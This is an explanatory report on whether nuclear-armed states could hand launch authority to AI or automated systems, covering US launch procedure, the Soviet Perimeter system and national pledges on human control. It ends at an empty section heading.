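# Could a State Let AI Launch Nuclear Weapons? Human Control, Its Limits and the States Least Bound by It

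## What does it mean to give a machine launch authority?

Launch authority is the recognised power to order the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In practically all of them, one person at the head of the state holds that power, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein in the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making Individual Versus Group Process*. To give it to a machine, a government would have to build a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, can launch nuclear weapons with no further human intervention, as defined in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). The Soviet Union came close in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. Armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for many other tasks, which raises the question of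 whether a nuclear-armed state could give AI launch authority, and what would stop it.

A leader's order to launch a nuclear missile passes through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, rules, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to warn of attack, make decisions and send orders. American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which will cost $154 billion to maintain and modernise from 2025 through 2034. Machines already do much of the work in NC3 without holding any authority over nuclear operations.

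### A launch decision, step by step

The American procedure is the best documented. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order.

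Missile flight times limit how long American commanders have to respond to an attack. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast about half that. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked out minute by minute what would happen if Russia launched and American commanders chose to retaliate before the warheads landed.

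Detecting a missile launch requires no human action. Within about a minute, infrared satellites pick up a rising missile's hot plume and transmit the data to several command centres at once. People become involved at the assessment stage. Warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and at Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, have until about the fourth minute to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes how they work from automated displays and check them by voice with the sensor sites. The final assessment rests on sensor data and the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. It also draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, normally heat-detecting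 satellites and radars that track objects in flight. In Blair's timeline, the radars find the missiles between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, and computers then update the predicted targets.

If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about the ninth minute. The STRATCOM commander then takes about a minute to explain the threat, the options and their consequences. Most of the options are prewritten plans that a military aide carries in a satchel called the "football". Blair (2018) reports in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that, in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and that sometimes none of them joined the conference, leaving the president alone with the head of STRATCOM.

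The president then has from about the tenth minute to the seventeenth to decide. Radars are still reporting during part of that window, so a president could begin weighing a response before radar has confirmed the first sensors' warning. Other estimates of the decision time are shorter. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at under ten minutes. Blair's earlier article gives six minutes or less in some high-threat cases, after a briefing of perhaps 30 seconds. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, estimates two or three minutes at best. In a submarine attack, a missile with a 15-minute flight would land before the order goes out, around the eighteenth minute in Blair's sequence, so every step would have to be shorter.

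Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) dispute this picture of a forced choice in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested. They point out that a president can always decline to launch or wait for more information, and that American missile submarines on patrol would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. They describe a process of going back and forth between assessing the situation and revising the options, with a launch as one possible result. But they accept that in the worst cases a president would have only minutes. The two accounts differ partly because Chambers and colleagues describe what a president is free to do, while Blair describes what checklists, exercises and the expectations of everyone on the line push a president towards.

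Once the president has chosen a plan, officers in the Pentagon's war room ask for proof of identity, and the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The war room then prepares a launch order, shorter than a tweet, and sends it directly to the submarines, bombers and missile crews by about the twentieth minute. The order contains the chosen plan, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and codes that show the order is genuine. Machines already do a good deal of this work. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) lists functions that states have automated, including rapid retargeting and the use of rockets to beam launch codes down to silos if other links fail.

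Crews of the land-based missiles take about two minutes to carry out a launch order. They compare the codes in the order with those in their own safes, aim and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signal. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order, and nobody could call them back.

So people act mainly in the middle and at the very end of the launch process, and only the president's choice is an exercise of launch authority. The president's card proves the president's identity, but the war room and its alternates hold the codes that go into the launch order. When those codes match, Blair notes, the crews assume that the order came from the president. A computer that held the codes and could transmit them could therefore start a nuclear war with human crews still at work in every silo, so the presence of people in the chain does not settle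 who, or what, holds launch authority.

### Always and never

Every nuclear command system must ensure that the weapons always work when the leader orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never work otherwise. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call these two demands the always-never dilemma because many measures that help with one make the other harder to meet. They add that civilian leaders also want tighter control over nuclear weapons than over anything else the military owns, which complicates both demands.

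The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out the numerical limits that American engineers work to on the "never" side. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime under normal conditions. In a plausible accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. No comparable figure covers the chance that a president orders a launch on a false alarm, which is a failure of judgement rather than hardware.

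Two-person rules guard against an insider acting alone. Whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon, at least two certified people must be present, each able to recognise when the other does something wrong. The launch room of the Titan II, a Cold War missile, was built on the same idea. Two keys had to be turned at the same moment, and Wellerstein (2018) records in *Two-man rule* that the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

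Coded locks are meant to stop people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without an order. The best known are permissive action links, which block arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code. The codes arrive with the launch order, so a rogue missile crew would not have them. Another lock, inside the warhead, is an electrical switch that opens only when it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. The pattern represents human intent, and the Defense Department's rules forbid storing it in the weapon and require a human to enter it. An American government that wanted automatic launch would therefore apparently have to change a rule of weapon design as well as a policy.

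These safeguards involve a trade-off that the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) calls a "usability paradox": the weapons must be usable enough to convince an enemy that they would be launched in time, but not so usable that one person or one fault could set them off. Procedures also fail. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

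The "always" side has its own remedy, pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. In 1957, President Eisenhower authorized certain commanders to use nuclear weapons when there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations; Blair says the practice lasted through Reagan's. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, until Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended narrowing it in 1968. Whether any pre-delegation survives today is not public knowledge.

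Pre-delegation weakens the protection that coded locks provide. It is meant for when every link to the president has been lost, so the commander must already have everything needed to send a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that the commander could therefore also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain of command. An automatic launch system would have the same problem. It would also need working codes in advance, so anyone who corrupted it, or any fault that triggered it, could cause it to send an order that looked genuine.

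### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Discussions of automation borrow three phrases from the debate on conventional weapons. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it, a definition that the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes from a 2012 Defense Department text. A human "on the loop" supervises the machine and can stop it, but it otherwise proceeds without input. When the human is "out of the loop", nobody takes part after activation. Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions of their own.

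For nuclear launch, the important difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop" is what happens when nobody responds. A launch that needs human approval does not happen, while one that a human can only veto goes ahead. It would go ahead whether the leaders were dead, unable to communicate, or still arguing over whether the warning was real.

A phrase in American law captures the stricter standard. Congress said in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A positive human action is a deliberate act without which the launch cannot go ahead, so failing to object does not count. The wording applies to carrying out a decision the president has already made, so it protects the later steps more clearly than the decision itself.

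### A ladder of automation

"AI in nuclear weapons" can mean anything from a better radar filter to a computer that starts a war. These uses can usefully be ordered by how much of the decision they leave to people.

| Use of the machine | What the machine does | What people still do | Launch authority delegated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in early warning | Sorts sensor data and flags possible attacks | Judge the warning, decide, order and launch | No |
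| AI proposing options | Drafts or ranks responses | Choose a response, order and launch | No |
| Conditional automatic launch | Launches if sensors register conditions fixed in advance | Write the conditions and switch the system on | Yes, within those conditions |
| Launch at the machine's discretion | Works out for itself whether, when and at what to launch | Switch the system on | Yes, without fixed limits |

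A state has delegated launch authority if, once the system is on, weapons could launch even if every person with authority to decide did nothing. This test separates the upper half of the table from the lower. It counts a system with a human veto as delegation, as well as one that sends valid orders to obedient human crews. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, falls just short. Its sensors monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions, and if its link to the leadership was down, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act.

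AI is now entering early-warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, November 2026) describes American warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting what they report. It cites machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks, and plans by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Publicly known tools to support the leader's decision are less advanced. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading work on a display to give the president a clearer picture than a voice call can. The display would inform the decision but not recommend a strike. A system that ranked the options would still leave authority with the president, but people's tendency to accept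 a machine's output (automation bias) could mean that the president exercised little independent judgment.

Conditional automatic launch does not need AI. Engineers could have built such a system in the 1970s with seismic sensors, a radio check and a timer. AI would matter more for the last row of the table, where the machine has to interpret a situation its designers did not foresee. Nothing in the public record suggests that any state has built such a machine. A promise specifically about AI could therefore fail to cover the older, simpler kind of automation.

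A rule of "No AI in NC3" would forbid the uses in all four rows of the table, including software that distinguishes missiles from satellites or detects faulty sensors. The narrower rule of "No AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons" would forbid only the last two, or perhaps the last three if advice counts as part of deciding. Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue in the White House, calls the first rule "profoundly wrong" in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He expects AI to be used throughout NC3, with large benefits for early warning and detection, and wants the restriction to apply to the decision itself.

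The narrower demand is easier for a government to accept, but a president who alone decides to launch may still rely on a picture of events that software has assembled. Shanahan, a lieutenant general, worries that leaders may not know this, because AI in conventional intelligence and surveillance systems can shape the information that reaches the nuclear conference. He wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear-armed state intending to put AI directly into its NC3. The missile-warning projects that Agahi lists make that claim hard to maintain for the United States, because the US government itself describes missile warning as part of NC3. The claim still holds for the launch decision itself, since none of those projects gives software authority over it.

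### An officer and a machine

Leaders have already delegated launch authority to generals, and Schwartz and Horowitz treat delegating it to a machine as closely related. Both arrangements rely on instructions written in advance, and both preserve the threat of retaliation after the leader's death.

The safeguard people usually cite, that an officer can refuse an order, is weaker than it sounds in the ordinary American launch sequence. The war room normally sends the order straight to the crews. Senior commanders receive it at the same time, so they could hardly stop it. Blair doubted that officers so used to obeying civilian leaders would resist even if they could. According to the Congressional Research Service, doubts about an order's legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

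Refusal matters more under pre-delegation, because the officer has to decide whether the stated conditions hold. Eisenhower asked that his commanders be "of one mind as to the letter and the spirit" of their instructions, and following the spirit requires someone who can recognize when following the letter would be absurd. A commander who has lost contact with Washington can try another line, ask whether anyone has seen an explosion, or wait another ten minutes. A conditional launch system can do these things only if its designers included them. It also has no stake in the outcome and, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, does not consider that a launch may be irrational or enormously harmful unless someone has programmed it to.

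An officer's discretion can also lead him to strike without authorisation. General Curtis LeMay, then head of the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them before they left the ground, though that decision belonged to the president. A machine with fixed launch conditions would not exceed its instructions out of conviction or ambition, so the fear of rogue commanders is a real argument for automation. But the same discretion allows an officer to hold back, and a government that automates the launch loses that restraint along with the risk of an officer striking too early.

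## Has any state automated a nuclear launch before?

No public evidence shows that any state has fielded a system that, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, which some who knew of it called Mertvaya Ruka, or Dead Hand. By most accounts, it automated nearly everything except the final decision, which a few officers in a bunker would make. Some Soviet officials described a more automatic system. The testimony for both accounts comes mainly from interviews with retired officers and engineers.

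### Why the Soviet Union built it

Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill them or cut their links to the nuclear forces before they could retaliate. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, *The Dead Hand* (2009), dates this fear to the late 1970s. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), he points to a secret directive President Carter signed in 1980 that made the Soviet leadership a target. He says Pentagon officials then leaked it so that Moscow would know. From late 1983 the United States also stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Kremlin thought they could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes.

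Soviet specialists also doubted that their forces would receive an order to retaliate. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full-scale attack the country could launch only 2% of its missiles. The rocket forces' research institute put the figure at 10%.

Accounts differ on which American move mattered most. Thompson (2009), in the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives a large role to President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. Hoffman's research suggests that the Pershing missiles mattered more. In the third quarter of 1983, the Soviet commission that ran the arms industry held about twenty meetings on them and none on the shield. But neither can explain why work on the system began. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the arms industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee,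 said that engineers started designing its rockets in the mid-1960s. The tension of the early 1980s more plausibly explains why the Soviet leadership wanted the system finished.

### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter was only partly active in peacetime. Someone at the top had to activate it in a crisis, and sources differ on how. In Hoffman's account, the Soviet leader would switch it on after a warning of an imminent strike. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes a message from the General Staff, the highest military body, to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that stopped lower ranks from launching missiles on their own. Both accounts could be true if the leader gave the permission and the General Staff transmitted it. Withholding part of the codes made it harder for a fault or an intruder to send an order that looked genuine, but only until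 the General Staff sent the message.

The system then monitored a network of seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. It did not respond to reports of missiles in flight, so a false alarm from a satellite could not have met its conditions.

If the sensors registered an explosion, the system checked whether any link to the General Staff's war room still worked. Thompson reports that if a link survived and 15 minutes to an hour passed with no further signs of attack, the system would shut down, because someone was presumably still alive to give the launch order. If no link worked, launch authority passed to the people on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing every level of command in between.

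Hoffman describes the bunker as a concrete globe buried deep under a small town outside Moscow, with three or four duty officers inside. The officers could launch if all three conditions on their checklist were met: the leadership had activated the system, communications with the leaders and commanders had stopped, and there was seismic or other evidence of nuclear strikes. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on Perimeter, stressed to Thompson that the crew "can" launch. Yarynich had first-hand experience of Soviet nuclear command communications. West Hawaii Today (2012) reports that in November 1983 he spent ten days in a waterlogged tunnel in the Urals, proving that a radio signal could get out of a new command post inside the mountain.

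The crew would launch the nuclear missiles indirectly, by firing command rockets that carried radio transmitters and stood in silos hardened against blast and electromagnetic pulse. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference work on Russia's arsenal edited by the physicist Pavel Podvig, these rockets would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously transmitting the launch order and the unlocking codes. Missiles in silos could then launch with no action by their local crews. Blair says the same of missiles on trucks. According to the chapter, submarines and bombers could probably receive the signal too.

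In the usual American launch sequence, people still turn keys at the final step, whereas in this system the officers in the globe would have been the last people to act before thousands of warheads launched.

The Soviet military tested the chain on 13 November 1984. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order from space to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence about the bunker, because a successful relay would look the same from outside whether an officer or a circuit had started it.

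### Secrecy and restraint

The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, even though a system can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it. The Soviet Union's own chief arms negotiator didn't know about it at the time either. Hoffman suspects that Soviet commanders feared the Americans would target the system if they learned of it, though he admits he has no proof.

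Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson another explanation, which was that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who sees an ambiguous radar signal and believes he can retaliate only in the next few minutes has a strong reason to launch. With Perimeter on, he could wait to see whether anything exploded.

The reasoning is sound, and Perimeter may have given a nervous leader a reason to wait, but Soviet commanders kept the option of launching on warning, before any warhead had landed. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who was responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said that their main objective was to be able to launch as soon as sensors detected an attack. In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-funded study based on conversations with former Soviet officials,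 he boasted that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site.

Soviet engineers also used automation to keep a leader from starting a nuclear war alone. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the leader could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. For a first strike, with no attack to detect, the central command post would have had to create the signal by hand, on orders from both the leader and the defence minister.

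### Was there a fully automatic version?

Soviet engineers certainly designed an automatic launch system, and probably more than one. According to the chapter, the original plan for Perimeter was that the leadership would activate the system in advance, and the command rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. People would have been only "on the loop". The planners dropped the idea because the stop order might fail. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run the missile industry's main research institute, described another design to Hines and colleagues, in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would trigger the command rockets directly if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate.

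The main dispute is whether any such trigger entered service. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) sets out the conflicting testimony from the Pentagon study. The table also includes what Yarynich told Thompson.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, rocket forces | In place in 1992, to be switched on only in a crisis | Hines and colleagues |
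| Kataev | Central Committee adviser on the arms industry | Deployed, for use only in a crisis | Burr and Savranskaya |
| Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | Designed, then rejected and "never realized" | Hines and colleagues |
| Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | Explored, then halted as too dangerous and unreliable | Burr and Savranskaya |
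| Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | Several designs before 1985, all rejected by the high command | Thompson |

Surikov's account conflicts with Korobushin's. Surikov said that the director of his institute and the party secretary for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev, by then apparently chief of the General Staff, turned it down on Korobushin's advice. Nine months before Surikov's interview, Korobushin had told the same interviewer that the system existed and that nobody would need to push a button. Either Surikov was wrong about who opposed the trigger, or Korobushin described as operational a system he had helped to stop.

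Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate, because he gave his version while arguing that American plans to target Soviet leaders would have been futile. He and Kataev, the two witnesses for deployment, may also not be independent. Kataev took part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Kataev's office, although the researchers normally tried to question people separately to keep them from echoing one another. Kataev's papers later became the main source for Hoffman's book, according to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, yet Hoffman concluded that Soviet leaders had drawn up a fully automatic system and backed off because they thought it too risky to entrust the decision to computers.

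The case against deployment also rests on fewer sources than it seems to. Thompson relied heavily on Yarynich, and Hoffman drew on him too. The chapter in Podvig's book acknowledges that there is almost no information about Russian nuclear command, and its notes cite Blair and Yarynich. But Surikov and Danilevich gave their accounts separately, and Surikov admitted that the high command had rejected his team's work. Most likely, engineers developed an automatic trigger in some detail and the high command rejected it around 1984 or 1985. Nobody outside Russia can check whether the equipment was ever installed and left switched off.

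Some of the disagreement may be about words. Blair wrote in 1993 that only a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automated. Yarynich described people who could choose whether to launch. Both could be describing the same officers. In a discussion of accidental war, RAND, an American research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership", a description that would be true with or without a crew.

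The key question is whether the crew would really have made a decision. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that an officer alone underground, with a checklist and every sign that his country had been destroyed, would surely launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say whether he would have pushed the button himself.

### What Russian officials have said since

The command rockets remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. The chapter in Podvig's book, written about a decade later, describes Perimeter as a backup communications channel whose rockets launch only on a person's order. In 2009 Podvig called it "just another cog in the machine", while Thompson said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it was still in place but on lower alert.

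Serving Russian officers have seldom discussed Perimeter. The clearest statement came in 2011, when Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the system existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to get a launch command to missiles that other channels could not reach. This matches the chapter's account but does not indicate whether the system has an automatic trigger. Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same forces, later said that the system was functioning and had been improved. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* notes that it is unclear what he meant by either word.

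Some supposed confirmations are even weaker. In November 2020, President Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control, however modern it already was. The Moscow Times (2020) mentioned Perimeter in its story on the meeting, but it drew on earlier reports and did not report that Putin had discussed the system.

Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, advised President Trump during an online quarrel on 31 July 2025 to remember how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The exchange shows that a senior Russian politician finds the name useful as a threat, and that an American president may respond to it. It contains no technical information, and Medvedev would have had the same reason to write the post whether the system was a few ageing rockets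 or a fully automatic machine.

The claim that command rockets still exist is well supported, since it comes from an officer who commanded them at the time. Claims that Russia has since made the system automatic or added AI to it have no comparable support.

### Other answers to the same fear

American planners worried about decapitation too. Blair (2014) mentions declassified studies which all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. The United States built several of the same components as the Soviet Union. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service on Minuteman missiles from 1967 to 1991, carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. People would have recorded a launch message and fired the rocket, and bomber, submarine and missile crews would then have had to act on the message. Perimeter's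 rockets could launch silo-based missiles directly, without action by missile crews.

The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions around the world. Thompson reports that it never connected the sensors to the rockets, because it feared accidents. For about three decades it kept an aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air at all times, whose crew could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Unlike the Soviet government, it told its rival about the arrangement.

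The legal basis for such launches was the pre-delegation that began under Eisenhower. According to declassified papers that Blair cites, some mid-grade generals and admirals held this authority, as well as the most senior ones. Blair wrote in his 1993 article that American commanders could order retaliation under nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's, namely if they had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

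Blair argues that the Soviet Union automated retaliation because giving generals the authority to launch was unthinkable in a system of rigid central control. But if Yarynich was right about the crew, the Soviet system also pre-delegated authority, since its officers could launch once stated conditions held. The Soviet version differed in that the power lasted only for a crisis, machines determined whether the conditions held, and the power could fall to a junior officer instead of a four-star general. Soviet leaders may have found this the least threatening form of pre-delegation available, because an officer sealed in a bunker had no power to launch until the General Staff activated the system.

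Britain's system uses much less machinery. On taking office, each prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine's commander. Each stays locked in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British state and killed the prime minister and any deputy. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office. Former officials have described the usual choices as retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander, or placing the submarine under an ally's command.

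These "letters of last resort" preserve a leader's decision after death, as an automatic system would, but that decision may be not to launch. They also depend on a submarine that can stay hidden for weeks, which gives its commander time to look for signs that the government survives. A state that keeps most of its weapons in known silos has less time to check, which helps explain why the Soviet Union put so much effort into speed.

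### What AI would add

The rule at the centre of Perimeter is simple enough to write in one line:

launch = A and E and N and H

Here A means that the leadership has activated the system, E that sensors have registered nuclear explosions, N that there is no contact with the leadership, and H that the crew has decided to launch. Everything else, from the sensors to the missile launch, was already automatic. Removing H from the rule turns Perimeter into a conditional automatic launch system. Surikov's team designed a way to do this with early-1980s technology, but senior officers' distrust of it was an obstacle.

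So a government would not need AI for this step, and AI would not solve the problem that worried the Soviet planners, which was that a system might not stop when told to. When an interviewer asked Korobushin about earthquakes setting off the Dead Hand, he said that the system was off and did not claim that its sensors could tell an earthquake from a nuclear explosion.

AI would matter more to a government that wanted a system to do a harder job than Perimeter's. Perimeter responded to nuclear explosions, which are fairly easy to detect. A system that launched on warning would have to determine from radar and satellite data whether missiles were really coming, and AI software that combines many uncertain signals might do this better than fixed thresholds. It could also look for signs that leaders were alive when the main communication lines were down, or choose targets according to which missiles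 had survived. In 2019, two American analysts proposed an AI-based "dead hand" for the United States.

These abilities would make the machine harder to check. A system with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight possible combinations, so an engineer can work out in advance what it will do in each, though a faulty sensor might still supply the wrong input. A model trained to weigh thousands of readings has too many combinations to work through this way. Its designers could test it on simulated attacks, but they have no real nuclear war to compare the simulations with.

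## What have the nuclear-armed states said about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control over nuclear weapons, but in different terms. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people involved in every critical step, from informing a leader to launching the weapons. Ordinarily read, that promise rules out the automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed. China, Russia and India have used shorter or vaguer wording, which would allow a government to build such a trigger and deny that it had broken a promise. Pakistan has backed the Western wording without making a clear promise about its own weapons. Israel and North Korea appear to have made no statement.

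### An American idea and a Western pledge

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body set up by the US Congress, urged Washington to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The recommendation appears in its final report's chapter on *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission regarded this as existing American policy, since Pentagon guidance already required the president's explicit authorisation for any nuclear use. A public statement would mainly reassure other governments.

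The commission accepted that nobody could verify such promises but thought they could still help. It saw the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side takes a risk it would rather avoid because it expects the other side to do the same. A government that believes its rivals are not building risky launch systems has less reason to build one itself. But the commission admitted in a footnote that some leaders might automate because they trust machines more than people to carry out a launch order. A rival's promise would not change their minds. Perimeter does not fit the dilemma well either. Soviet leaders wanted it because they feared American missiles, and an American promise about automation would not have removed those missiles.

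Chris McGuire, then at the White House, proposed in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decisions. He told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea "weird" and asked why anyone would do such a thing. In his account, the sentence got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because the drafters had more pressing concerns. Pranay Vaddi, who later ran arms control policy at the National Security Council, also told ChinaTalk that nuclear specialists were preoccupied with delayed weapons programmes, Russia and China, and did not see why AI changed much. If their recollections are right, the administration adopted the sentence that became the model for later pledges without much argument over what it would forbid.

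Britain published the first pledge on 15 June 2022, in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The Arms Control Association quotes the government's promise to ensure that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The Conservatives were in power then, but Luke Pollard, a defence minister in the later Labour government, repeated the pledge almost word for word in a reply that the UK Defence Journal reported in *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*.

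The broadest commitment came six weeks later, on 29 July. France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) to that year's review meeting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five states as nuclear powers. The three states promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on the use of nuclear weapons, and called this long-standing policy. The sentence does not mention AI, so it applies to a seismic sensor wired to a rocket as much as to a neural network.

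The same paper contains two related promises. One is to have procedures that give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information and consider what to do. That is hard to reconcile with the few minutes that Blair and others expect a president to have. The other is to keep the weapons under "persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations.

The American review, published in October 2022, committed the United States, "in all cases", to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The dates on the documents show that Britain and France made their pledges earlier, although Vaddi remembered them as following the American review. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang 2024) reports that in October 2024 a new Biden administration framework barred the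 administration's agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other requirements, but not from this one.

### The clause that disappeared and came back

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States tried to extend the formula beyond the nuclear powers by unveiling a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The draft asked all states to keep human control over the same "actions critical" to nuclear use, the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. No other country publicly signed it.

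The version of the declaration that won support in November 2023 had no nuclear clause. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought this would legitimise them. So the clause was dropped because of states without nuclear weapons, and we can infer little from its removal about whether any nuclear power wanted freedom to automate. More than 50 countries had endorsed the declaration by March 2024.

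Only general guidance on military AI remained. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) prints the final text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, had helped develop the text. Under the declaration, states should train users to resist automation bias and should be able to switch off deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. An automatic launch system with an off switch could meet the second requirement, though it would leave people only "on the loop".

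The nuclear clause returned in September 2024 at a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The REAIM Summit's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024) calls it "especially crucial" to maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The latter phrase addressed the objection that had blocked the clause a year earlier, since a state could now endorse it without seeming to accept that nuclear weapons were permanent. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states in support, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

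China attended the summit but did not sign the blueprint. The headline of a news agency report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), makes the refusal sound more specific than it was. The blueprint is non-binding, and only half of one of its 20 paragraphs deals with nuclear decisions, so China may have objected to something else. India did not sign either, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

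### How Biden and Xi came to publish the same sentence

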